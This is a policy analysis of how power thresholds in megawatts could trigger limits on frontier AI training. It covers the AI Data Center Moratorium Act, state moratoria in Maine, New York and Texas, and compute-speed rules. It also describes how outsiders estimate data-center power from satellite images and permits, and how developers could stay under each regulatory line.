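xAI trained Grok 4 at Colossus 1, and in 2026 it agreed to rent the entire site to Anthropic, a competitor. The hardware did not change, and Epoch AI lists the same computing capacity for the site in February and May 2026. Anthropic can use the chips to train a new Claude model or to serve existing ones, and the site's power capacity would be the same either way.

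Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity last year, and those not dedicated to AI accounted for two-thirds of it, according to Our World in Data, which notes that the distinction isn't always clear. A power threshold without a test for AI chips would therefore also cover data centers that run email, video streaming and online banking.

Restricting the rule to AI chips helps only partly, because many of those chips are not used to train frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) probably had less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Google says that about half of its AI computing capacity goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and also serves Google's Gemini models to companies. Meta used about half of its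 capacity for systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see, according to outside estimates from mid-2025.

Training takes a larger share at companies that specialize in frontier models. Tom's Hardware calculated that about two-thirds of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, and up to a third went to serving customers.

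But only a small part of that spending goes to the final training runs that an operation count would measure. At the three companies Denain and Wu examined, final runs took 10–23% of research computing. If Anthropic resembled those companies, final runs would take roughly 6–15% of its computing. This estimate combines figures from different companies and years, and spending is an imperfect guide to power, so it shows only the likely order of magnitude. For every megawatt used for a final run, a frontier developer probably uses several more for experiments, serving customers and other work.

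These shares are company-wide averages, and the split at a particular site can differ from them and change over time. A developer could use one data center only for training for three months, then use it to serve customers for the rest of the year. It could also change the split from hour to hour, training more at night when fewer people use its products. Even the developer's internal records may not separate the two cleanly, because reinforcement learning has the model generate large numbers of answers, much as it does for customers.

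A regulator enforcing a halt has two options. It could treat every site above the power threshold as if it were training, which would also shut down services to millions of users. Or it could let large sites operate on condition that they don't train. The threshold would then identify which buildings to inspect, and inspectors would need the developer's records or access to its chips to find out whether a site is training models.

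## Which laws and proposals draw a line in megawatts?

A regulator who can't tell training from other work could instead let existing data centers keep running and ban new ones. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed this in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a House version in June. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would ban building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment.

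### Which sites the Moratorium Act covers

The AI Data Center Moratorium Act would cover any site that meets either of two tests. Under the first, a site of any size is covered if it is used to develop or run AI models "at scale". Under the second, a site above 20 MW is covered if it can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack, or if its cooling system brings liquid to the hardware. The bill would therefore cover some AI sites below 20 MW and some larger sites that do no AI work. News reports often reduce this definition to a single number. For example, Oladimeji (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders unveil AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, wrote that the bill applies to AI facilities exceeding 20 MW.

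| Example | Does the bill cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 5 MW site that trains AI models at scale | Yes | Its use is enough |
| 30 MW site with air-cooled 10 kW racks, running email and online banking | No | It meets neither test |
| 30 MW site with liquid cooling, running weather simulations | Yes | It meets the hardware test |
| 15 MW site with liquid cooling, running weather simulations | No | It is below 20 MW and does no AI work |
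| Two neighboring 12 MW sites with liquid cooling and no AI work, owned by sister companies | Yes | They count as one 24 MW site |
| The same two sites, owned and run by unrelated companies | No | Each counts separately |

The hardware test describes current AI sites well. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one rack draw 20.4 kW, and a 72-chip GB200 rack draws about 130 kW. The test would also cover many scientific supercomputers, which pack their processors just as tightly.

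The bill doesn't define "at scale", so operators of small sites could dispute whether the use test applies to them. The use test is also hard to apply to a site that hasn't been built, because the bill refers to sites that "are used" for AI. Officials can apply the hardware test to construction plans, since it depends on how the site is "designed or equipped".

A site is over the bill's threshold if either its maximum rated capacity or its peak load exceeds 20 MW, so an operator couldn't avoid the test by running a 30 MW building at 19 MW. The bill doesn't specify whether the threshold applies to IT power or facility power, but its definition of a data center includes all the buildings and equipment, so facility power is the natural reading.

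Two further clauses determine what counts as one data center. The buildings must stand on a single site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites", and their owners or operators must be the same or under common control. The number of tenants doesn't matter, so a landlord couldn't treat each rented hall as a separate data center. "Otherwise connected" could mean a shared electrical substation or a fiber-optic link between two cities. On the widest reading, all the sites on a company's private network would be one data center.

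### What would stop, and what would restart it

No construction or upgrade of an AI data center could "commence or proceed", so work on half-built sites would stop. Owners could keep operating existing sites and training models of any size on them.

A major weakness of power limits is that an owner can add computing by installing newer chips. The bill's ban on upgrades would prevent this if replacing chips counts as upgrading, a term the bill doesn't define. An operator that replaced a failed server with a newer model could argue that it was only repairing the site.

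The freeze would end only when two conditions were met. Congress would first have to pass one or more laws ensuring that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release;
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, with policies to prevent job losses;
- new data centers don't raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, that they create union jobs, and that affected communities can reject them.

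One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. The bill has no expiry date, but a later Congress could repeal the freeze without meeting any of the bill's conditions.

These conditions are a poor match for a halt meant to prevent dangerous models. A review before release doesn't cover training, or models that a developer uses only internally, so construction could resume without anyone having approved a training run. Conversely, even if Congress passed strict rules on training, the freeze would continue until Congress had also dealt with electricity bills and union labor.

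The Secretary of Energy would have to publish a quarterly report covering every AI data center, including those already running. The bill lists eleven kinds of information, among them energy use, water use, noise, wages and financing. The list omits the number and type of chips, so a reader would have to guess them to convert a site's power into operations. The secretary could check compliance by issuing subpoenas, requiring written answers, inspecting sites and attaching conditions to future permits. The bill sets no fines and gives the secretary no express power to close a site.

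Both versions of the bill have the same definition, freeze and export rules, judging by the House text that Ocasio-Cortez posted, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The press releases differ slightly on what the bill would protect. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) includes "the future of humanity" in its list. The Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) replaces this with "long-term economic and social stability", although the House text keeps the Sanders wording.

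Both versions are still pending in committee, according to LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) and *US HB9442* (2026). Sanders's Senate bill has no cosponsors, and Ocasio-Cortez's House bill has nine. Daly (2026) of the Associated Press reported in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* that most lawmakers in both parties had rejected the idea and that the bill was unlikely to advance.

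### Power lines drawn for other purposes

By June 2026, 14 states had considered or were considering a moratorium on data-center construction, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026). Their main concerns were electricity prices, the grid and the environment.

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a bill with a megawatt threshold. *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* would have barred state and local authorities from issuing permits for data centers of 20 MW or more until November 2027. Its definition of a data center covers any facility that mainly holds equipment for processing, storing and transmitting digital information, whether or not it runs AI.

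Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill in April 2026 because it did not exempt a $550 million data center planned for a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. In her veto letter, she called a moratorium otherwise appropriate (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026). The developers expected the project to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. A national freeze would face many similar requests for exemptions, and each one granted would leave a site where someone could train models.

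New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on permits for new data centers, also with a 20 MW threshold. The pause doesn't apply to projects already under construction, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval*. On July 14, while Governor Kathy Hochul was still considering that bill, she signed an executive order pausing permits for up to a year for projects of 50 MW or more, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). The order covers new and expanded sites, but only if the state had not yet declared their applications for certain environmental permits complete, as PoliticsNY's *New York pauses permits for largest data centers* (2026) reports.

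The difference between 20 and 50 MW may matter little for the largest projects. According to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*, 28 large data centers are waiting for a grid connection in the state, with a combined load of 9,682 MW, or about 346 MW each on average.

Texas's 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, regulates large users of electricity without stopping construction. It sets standards for customers that request a connection of more than 75 MW at a single site, though the state's utility commission can lower that number, according to Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* requires these customers to help pay for their connection. The threshold is based on load on the grid, so it also covers a factory that requests 80 MW.

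The highest of these thresholds benefits developers. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new load for AI work such as training and inference. Such projects can qualify for loans, grants and tax incentives, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The order gives a developer planning a 95 MW site a reason to enlarge it, whereas a halt triggered by power capacity would encourage the developer to keep it small.

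The European Union has the lowest line, at 500 kilowatts. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centers whose IT equipment has at least that much power demand to report on their energy performance every year. That is enough power for about 240 GB200s. At 40% utilization, they could perform 10^25 operations in eight months, enough to train a model that regulators would presume to pose systemic risk under the AI Act.

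The next table compares how much training each threshold allows in 100 days on GB200s, using the same PUE of 1.3 and 40% utilization as the earlier megawatt conversions.

| Rule | Line | Effect on sites at or above the line | Operations in 100 days at the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy directive | 0.5 MW of IT power | Yearly reporting | 4×10^24 |
| Maine's vetoed bill | 20 MW | No permits until November 2027 | 1.3×10^26 |
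| New York legislature's bill | 20 MW | No new state environmental permits for a year | 1.3×10^26 |
| Moratorium Act (hardware test) | 20 MW, with dense racks or liquid cooling | No building or upgrading | 1.3×10^26 |
| New York's executive order | 50 MW | Pause on certain permits for up to a year | 3.2×10^26 |
| Texas's Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW | Connection standards and costs | 4.8×10^26 |
| US permitting order | 100 MW of new load for AI | Financial support and faster permits | 6.4×10^26 |

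The 20 MW line is close to the 10^26-operation threshold in American AI laws, but only for runs of about this length on these chips. Maine's bill and New York's measures do not distinguish AI from other uses, so they would stop a video-streaming company's data center as readily as an AI developer's.

### A line in operations per second

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set a reporting threshold for computing clusters based on speed rather than electrical power or total operations. It covered any cluster in a single data center with network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its location and total computing power to the government.

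The Commerce Department proposed a permanent version in September 2024. It would have required quarterly reports, raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second and excluded the higher computing speeds that chip makers quote for sparse calculations. The department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order.

The rule measured capacity, as a power line does, but it didn't depend on how efficiently the chips used electricity:

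| Chip and number format | Chips for 10^20 operations per second | Facility power |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 101,000 | 190 MW |
| H100, 8-bit | 51,000 | 95 MW |
| GB200, 8-bit | 20,000 | 54 MW |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 5,700 | 22–27 MW |

Each generation of chips has lowered the power a site needs to reach this threshold. With H100s running in 8-bit arithmetic, only sites of 95 MW or more would have had to report, while a Rubin site of about 25 MW could reach the same speed. A fixed speed threshold therefore covers smaller and smaller sites while allowing the same rate of training.

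A power threshold is easier to apply than a computing-speed threshold, because an official who knows only a site's grid connection can tell whether it exceeds 50 MW. A speed threshold requires an inventory of the chips and must specify a number format. The order didn't specify one, so the owner of 60,000 H100s could have argued that they were below the threshold in the 16-bit arithmetic used for training.

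### What proposals for a halt measure instead

The Moratorium Act's findings cite two earlier calls to stop AI development, but neither sets a threshold in power or any other quantity a regulator could measure. The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked developers to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. A later statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

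A much more detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training above 10^23. Countries would also have to put any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 GPUs in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor its use.

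The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on operations. At 40% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would need about two and a half years to perform 10^24 operations, so an unmonitored cluster could break the training limit only very slowly. Each additional cluster that a developer ran in secret would increase the chance of discovery.

Power would make a poor substitute at this scale. A cluster of 16 H100s needs only about 30 kW, including cooling, so it could fit in an ordinary commercial building without unusual electrical equipment. The same 30 kW would support Rubin chips equal to about 60 H100s. A 20 MW line would be far too high, since a site that size could perform 10^24 operations on GB200s in 19 hours. In MIRI's plan, power is one of the things inspectors could measure at a declared facility to check what its chips are doing.

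Enforcing MIRI's treaty would therefore require much more information than enforcing the Moratorium Act. Governments would have to track small numbers of chips and monitor what people do with them. Under the Act, inspectors would mostly need to find out whether anyone was building or re-equipping a large site.

### Would a construction freeze slow AI?

The bill's sponsors claim that it would slow AI development, and Sanders's office said in his announcement that the aim was to "give democracy a chance to catch up". Training compute has been growing quickly partly because developers keep building larger data centers, and a freeze would remove capacity that they are already counting on.

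A freeze also avoids the hardest problem with using power as a trigger, which is separating training from serving customers. Existing sites could keep running, so the government wouldn't have to tell the two apart, and nobody would lose a chatbot they already use. The limit would apply to a developer's total computing, and the developer would decide how to divide it between training and serving.

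But this also lets the developer put more of its computing into training. Final training runs probably use around 10% of a frontier developer's computing. If a developer moved all of its computing to a single run, that run could be ten times larger without any new construction, which equals about 17 months of growth at a fivefold annual rate. The actual increase would be smaller, because no company would stop serving all its customers or give up all its experiments, but a developer could also make the run larger by training for longer.

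A freeze would never stop development completely, because methods would keep improving. Once developers had used up their reserves, effective training compute would grow through better methods alone, at 1.4 doublings a year instead of 3.7. A freeze could therefore slow development by more than half in the long run, though it would have less effect in the first year or two.

Critics of New York's pause argued that construction would move to other states, according to WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). They are probably right about AI, because a developer can train a model in Ohio and sell it in New York. A federal freeze would prevent moves to other states but not to other countries. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that a moratorium would amount to waving a "surrender flag" to China, as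 Daly reported.

From the day the bill became law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to ban the export of chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage for AI data centers, or for training and running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. The ban would also cover reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country. Comparable laws would have to match the conditions for ending the American freeze, and probably no country's laws do. An American developer therefore couldn't avoid the freeze by shipping its new chips to a site in Britain or the Gulf.

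These controls would be much less effective against countries that make their own chips, as China does. Huawei's Horinger site has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 stayed at its present size and Horinger grew 3.3-fold a year, the recent record pace, Horinger would catch up in a little over two years. That pace reflects sites with American-designed chips, so China would probably need longer. Even so, an American freeze could not "stop a global race" by itself, despite the claim from Sanders's office. The bill's findings cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as willing to slow down if other countries did the same.

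Computing might also jump suddenly after a freeze. If chips kept delivering 43% more computing per watt each year, a site built after a two-year freeze would have about twice the computing per megawatt of one built just before it, so developers could recover some of the lost growth in one round of construction. The bill's export ban would weaken this effect, because chip makers would have far fewer customers for new AI chips and less money to design better ones.

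## Can outsiders see how much power a data center draws?

Officials can enforce a power threshold only if they know which sites exceed it. A site's owner and electricity supplier know how much power it draws, but a regulator may want a figure that doesn't rely on either, and a government checking on a foreign rival would probably have to work without their help. Epoch AI publishes power estimates for large AI data centers based on satellite images, permits and company statements. These estimates are fairly good for how much power a large site could use, but much weaker for how much it is using at a given moment.

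### From a photograph to megawatts

The search for a data center usually starts with a news report, a company announcement or a social media post. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers scanned satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of cleared land, and compared the buildings with an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite, with pixels about ten meters wide, can show land clearing. Analysts need commercial images with pixels of about 30 centimeters to count the fans on a cooling unit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the price of commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer.

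An AI data center can look much like a warehouse, except for the cooling units around it or on its roof, the rows of backup generators, and the substation that connects it to the grid. Cooling is the best guide to power because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, which the site has to remove. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas convert the result into power:

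IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, and peak PUE is the PUE at full capacity.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model's estimate of the towers' total cooling capacity is 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document lists their water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is equivalent to 211.7 MW under standard industry conversions, less than 1% above the model's estimate.

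However, this match confirms only the building's cooling capacity, not its power. With a cooling overhead of 1.1, the formulas would give the building 191 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists only 79 MW for each building. Google may have installed spare towers, and the model's prediction can be as much as twice or as little as half a unit's real capacity, depending on how the operator runs it. A regulator who applied the formulas without adjustment would have estimated more than twice Epoch AI's figure.

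### How large are the errors?

Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, its cooling model predicted between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range makes the model look more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI had tuned it on the same data after finding larger errors. Epoch AI also estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is a better guide to their accuracy. By that estimate, if it puts a site at 100 MW, there is an 80% chance that the true figure is between 71 and 140 MW.

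Suppose a law sets a threshold of 20 MW of IT power. If errors are equally likely in both directions, an official would need an estimate of at least 28 MW to be 90% confident that a site was above the threshold, and an estimate of about 14 MW or less to be 90% confident that it was below. For an estimate between those two figures, the official would need better evidence.

The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and its model estimated the building's power at 1.5 GW. The researchers recognized that this was unrealistic for a building of that size and later learned what the equipment was. An error that only doubled the figure would have been harder to notice.

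Power estimates are more reliable when they draw on several sources. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW. At SpaceXAI's second Memphis site, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the IT power at about 830 MW based on a company filing, 850 MW based on the cooling equipment and 900 MW based on the gas turbines that supply it. Cleanview separately estimated that the site had 59 turbines in May 2026, with a combined capacity of about 1.3 GW, which implies 930 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4. These are two of the best-documented data centers in the world, so estimates for an obscure site would probably agree less closely.

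Company statements are useful for such comparisons but unreliable on their own. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that it had finished the steel structures of a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The Federation of American Scientists found that an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The steel seemed to be nearing completion only in August, although Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures". The company had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later postponed the end of the first phase to December 2026.

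### What the images miss

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026, the database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of capacity. The estimate for November 2026 is 45%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. The remaining capacity isn't necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and prioritizes the largest.

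Smaller sites are a more serious problem for a power trigger. Epoch AI acknowledges that the many data centers below 100 MW could together provide significant computing capacity. The Federation of American Scientists limited its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones can occupy ordinary commercial buildings without distinctive equipment outside. The 20 and 50 MW thresholds in recent American bills and orders are therefore at or below the sizes that outsiders can most easily see. A 20 MW site is still large enough for a training run of 10^26 operations.

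The power draw of some large data centers is also hard to estimate from outside. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips increase the power used in each rack. But other designs may also leave analysts less cooling equipment to count. In Inner Mongolia, the energy company Envision is building an 800 MW campus without conventional central chiller plants, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*.

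The biggest uncertainty is whether outsiders could find a data center whose owner wanted to hide it. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. Epoch AI's researchers found the Mississippi site after reading which county it was in. Their error figures show how well outsiders can measure a known site, but nobody knows how many hidden sites outsiders would miss.

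### A test in Inner Mongolia

Huawei's Horinger campus is harder to assess than Abilene or Memphis because outsiders usually have fewer documents to work with in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) relied mainly on the cooling equipment. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the north zone have few or no cooling towers. Because modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, they concluded from the sparse cooling that the north zone probably doesn't hold powerful AI chips. They estimated 286 MW of IT power for the four buildings with dense cooling in the other two zones.

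According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI compared the 286 MW estimate with a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators. Both figures are close to the estimate but suggest it may be somewhat high. If the substation also powers the cooling, it could support only about 250 MW of computing at a peak PUE of 1.2. Backup generators are weaker evidence, because the largest AI data centers increasingly install too few to carry their full load.

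Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what seemed to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, colored "ghosts" around the fans indicated that the fans were turning. They judged that three of the four buildings were running and that the fourth would be by December.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists the site at 170 MW, which covers only the three running buildings and assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied, the rate reported for the wider Horinger area. Applying the same rate to all four buildings gives 216 MW. A rule would therefore count the campus as 286 MW if it measured installed cooling, 216 MW if it measured occupied racks, and 170 MW if it also excluded the building not in use.

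An estimate of a site's power can depend more on which buildings are judged to be running than on measurements of their fans. Epoch AI has published a figure of 150 MW for Horinger in February 2026, but its current timeline shows only one building operating in early March, at 42 MW. An official applying a 50 MW threshold would have placed the site far above it using the first figure and below it using the second.

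Estimating the number of chips adds another large error, which a threshold set in megawatts avoids. Cottier and Bye worked out which Huawei chips were probably on sale about four months before each building opened, and estimated the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Even for Colossus 2, whose owner has disclosed much more, Epoch AI's published estimates include both 1.1 million and 1.5 million H100-equivalents for the same 946 MW.

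### Capacity is easier to see than use

All these estimates are of capacity rather than actual power draw. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that power consumption and the type and number of chips are hard to determine from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that images can't show the chips, but considers such images valuable for checking construction and broadly estimating capacity. An analyst can count the fans on a cooling tower and sometimes see that they are turning, but can't tell how fast, and a half-empty building may look the same as a full one.

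The Moratorium Act's 20 MW threshold applies to either rated capacity or peak load. Satellite images can help estimate rated capacity, but an inspector would need measurements to establish peak load.

Thermal images could improve outsiders' estimates of power draw, because a site that draws more power gives off more heat. In March 2026, SatVu launched a thermal satellite that can distinguish features about 3.5 meters across. The Federation of American Scientists expects that resolution to be sharp enough to show useful heat signatures from buildings and equipment, but leaves the testing to future research. The error in power estimates based on such images will be unknown until someone compares them with meter readings from known sites. Weather and the type of cooling would also affect how hot a roof looks in the images.

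### Who has the meter readings?

Electric utilities measure each large customer's energy use for billing. In the United States, they give the federal government annual sales totals by class of customer, such as residential or industrial, which don't reveal the consumption of a single data center. Grid operators publish some information about expected demand. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported announcements of large new loads in 2024. Such announcements help analysts find planned sites but don't show how much power is actually used.

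Memphis's city utility was unusually open about xAI's first site there, now called Colossus 1. In 2024 it published a satellite image marking an 8 MW substation and the location of a future 150 MW one. In May 2025 it announced that xAI was receiving 150 MW and had asked for another 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists inferred from the size of a third substation in a later image that its capacity was about 150 MW, which agreed with the utility's plan.

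Outsiders can often learn more from a data center's air-quality permit than from its electricity supplier. American data centers normally need these permits because their backup diesel generators pollute. According to Epoch AI, the permit documents give the number and capacity of the generators, and often include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. But local governments differ in what they put online, and a permit describes only what a company plans to install, and those plans may change.

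The yearly reports that Europe's Energy Efficiency Directive requires would help with planning, but a 100-day training run could end months before the next report, so a regulator couldn't use them to stop it.

A data center with an on-site power plant can run without drawing any electricity from the utility. In May 2026, according to Cleanview, Colossus 2 had no utility power and got all its electricity from gas turbines. A regulator relying on the utility's meter would have recorded zero for one of the largest data centers in the world. Scientific American reports that the turbines are in Southaven, Mississippi, and the electricity crosses the state border to the computers in Tennessee. When SemiAnalysis examined an image of the data center from August 2025, it counted 119 chillers, enough for about 200 MW of cooling, but could find no substation or turbines.

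Gas turbines can be seen from the air, however. At Colossus 1, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints the company began removing the extra ones, and in July officials approved 15 permanent turbines. A satellite image from October showed 12. The Federation of American Scientists presents this as an example of how outsiders can check whether a site's owner is obeying a permit.

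Power draw would be harder to estimate at sites that use wind and batteries. Envision's campus in Inner Mongolia has its own wind farms, with a combined capacity of 420 MW. Envision wants them to provide over 60% of the electricity for the first two phases, in which case the grid's meter would record less than half of what the campus uses. Outsiders couldn't work out the rest from the wind farms' capacity, because their output changes with the weather.

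A law could solve this problem by requiring a meter where electricity from any source enters the computing equipment. The meter would give the regulator a direct reading of IT power, but the regulator would need access to the site to install it and check that nobody had bypassed it.

### Can the pattern of use reveal training?

In training, thousands of chips calculate together and then wait while they exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when all the chips in Meta's cluster paused or resumed at once, for example to save a copy of the model, the data center's power use could change by tens of megawatts almost instantly. When a data center runs models for customers, requests arrive separately, which evens out the rapid swings, though demand is usually higher when people are awake.

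A detailed power record might therefore help tell the two apart, but an ordinary billing meter would not show the clearest sign. If a training step takes ten seconds, a meter that records a total every 15 minutes averages 90 steps into one number. The regulator would need readings taken inside the site several times a second.

Even these power patterns could mislead. Operators have good reason to smooth out the swings with batteries, because the swings strain the grid and their own equipment. A developer that trains at night, when it has fewer customers to serve, could also show a steady load all day, and reinforcement learning would look much like serving customers. A power pattern could give inspectors a reason to ask questions, but it would be weak evidence that a developer had broken a ban on training.

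The Federation of American Scientists sees a similar supporting role for satellite images in future AI agreements. It points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose imagery team helps check that countries are using nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. MIRI's draft treaty likewise includes power readings as only one of several checks on declared facilities.

Images and meters also don't identify who is using a data center. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a Chinese site's chips as only "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. A site's user can also change through a rental contract. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, an observer overhead would have had no reason to notice. Identifying the user is even harder at Colossus 2, which Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI share, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

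The US government has started to ask operators for this information. An export rule issued on November 16, 2026 requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center abroad that gives Chinese companies access to the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The rule treats a data center that won't answer questions about its customers as potentially in violation. A cluster of 760 H100s needs only about 1.4 MW, including cooling, so a satellite search would be unlikely to find it. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

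### How much warning does a building give?

Outsiders can estimate a large site's power more closely than the cost of most secret training runs. Epoch AI's 80% range for a site's IT power spans about a factor of two, while its assumptions for GPT-4.5 allow a ninefold range of costs. These are different kinds of range, so the comparison is rough. An operation count can be more accurate than either, but only if the developer publishes the details of its model. But a power estimate covers a whole site, which may be used to train several models or none.

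Its main advantage is timing. Outsiders usually learn about the cost and operation count of a model after its release, whereas they can watch a new site for a year or more before any training starts there. Among the sites in the original Frontier Data Centers Hub, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Smaller first stages can open sooner:

| Site | Starting point | First sign of use or readiness | Time between them |
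|---|---|---|---|
| Google Omaha | Land clearing, November 2021 | First building running, April 2024 | 28 months |
| Huawei Horinger | Land clearing, October 2023 | First building running, June 2025 | 20 months |
| Colossus 2 | Purchase of a warehouse, March 2025 | About 200 MW of cooling in place, August 2025 | Under 6 months |
| Colossus 1 | Start of construction | Site built, by the company's account | 122 days |

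xAI built Colossus 2 quickly partly because it bought an existing warehouse, so there was no land clearing for outsiders to notice. Building quickly may have made Colossus 1 less useful. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* cites Bloomberg reporting that the site was not uniform enough to serve as part of a larger training cluster. A developer trying to get ahead of a regulator might accept that disadvantage.

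The warning also applies only to new capacity. Once a site is running, its owner can start a training run without any visible change outside. Satellite images may also be too infrequent to catch changes that are visible. At Horinger, one building was almost complete in an image from May 12, 2026, and running in one from August 18. The 98-day gap between them is about as long as a large training run. A regulator could buy images more often, but it would need records from inside the building to determine when a run started.

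## How could a developer stay under each line, and does combining them help?

Even a regulator with complete records can only apply a rule as written, and developers can arrange their work to stay under the line. Some ways of doing this serve the rule's purpose. For example, a developer that halves its planned training run gets a weaker model. Other ways leave the model just as capable and change only the number that the regulator compares with the line.

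Heim and Koessler considered an operation count harder to manipulate than a benchmark score, which a developer might lower without making the model much less capable. Cost and power are also easier to lower than an operation count, because a developer can reduce both without changing the computation.

| What the developer changes | Operations | Cost at cloud prices | Power at each site | Resulting model |
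|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the planned run | Half | Half | The same or lower | Weaker |
| Uses chips that do more per dollar and per watt | The same | Lower | Lower | The same |
| Trains twice as long on half the chips | The same | About the same | Half | The same, but later |
| Splits the run between two equal sites | The same | The same or slightly higher | Half | The same |
| Adopts a better training method | Lower | Lower | The same or lower | The same |
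| Distills an existing larger model | Lower | Lower | The same or lower | Often close to the larger one |

Using new chips, or spreading the same training over more time or more sites, doesn't change the operation count. To stay under a FLOP limit with an equally capable model, a developer needs better methods, distillation, or an argument that some of its operations shouldn't count.

### Cost: which price, and for which computing?

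If a law accepted a developer's own accounts, a company that owned its chips could stay under a cost threshold by charging its training team a low internal price to use them. SB 1047 prevented this by valuing every run at market prices. New York's 2025 text did the same, and the commentary *RTFB the RAISE Act* called the New York definition "as clear and generous as one could hope".

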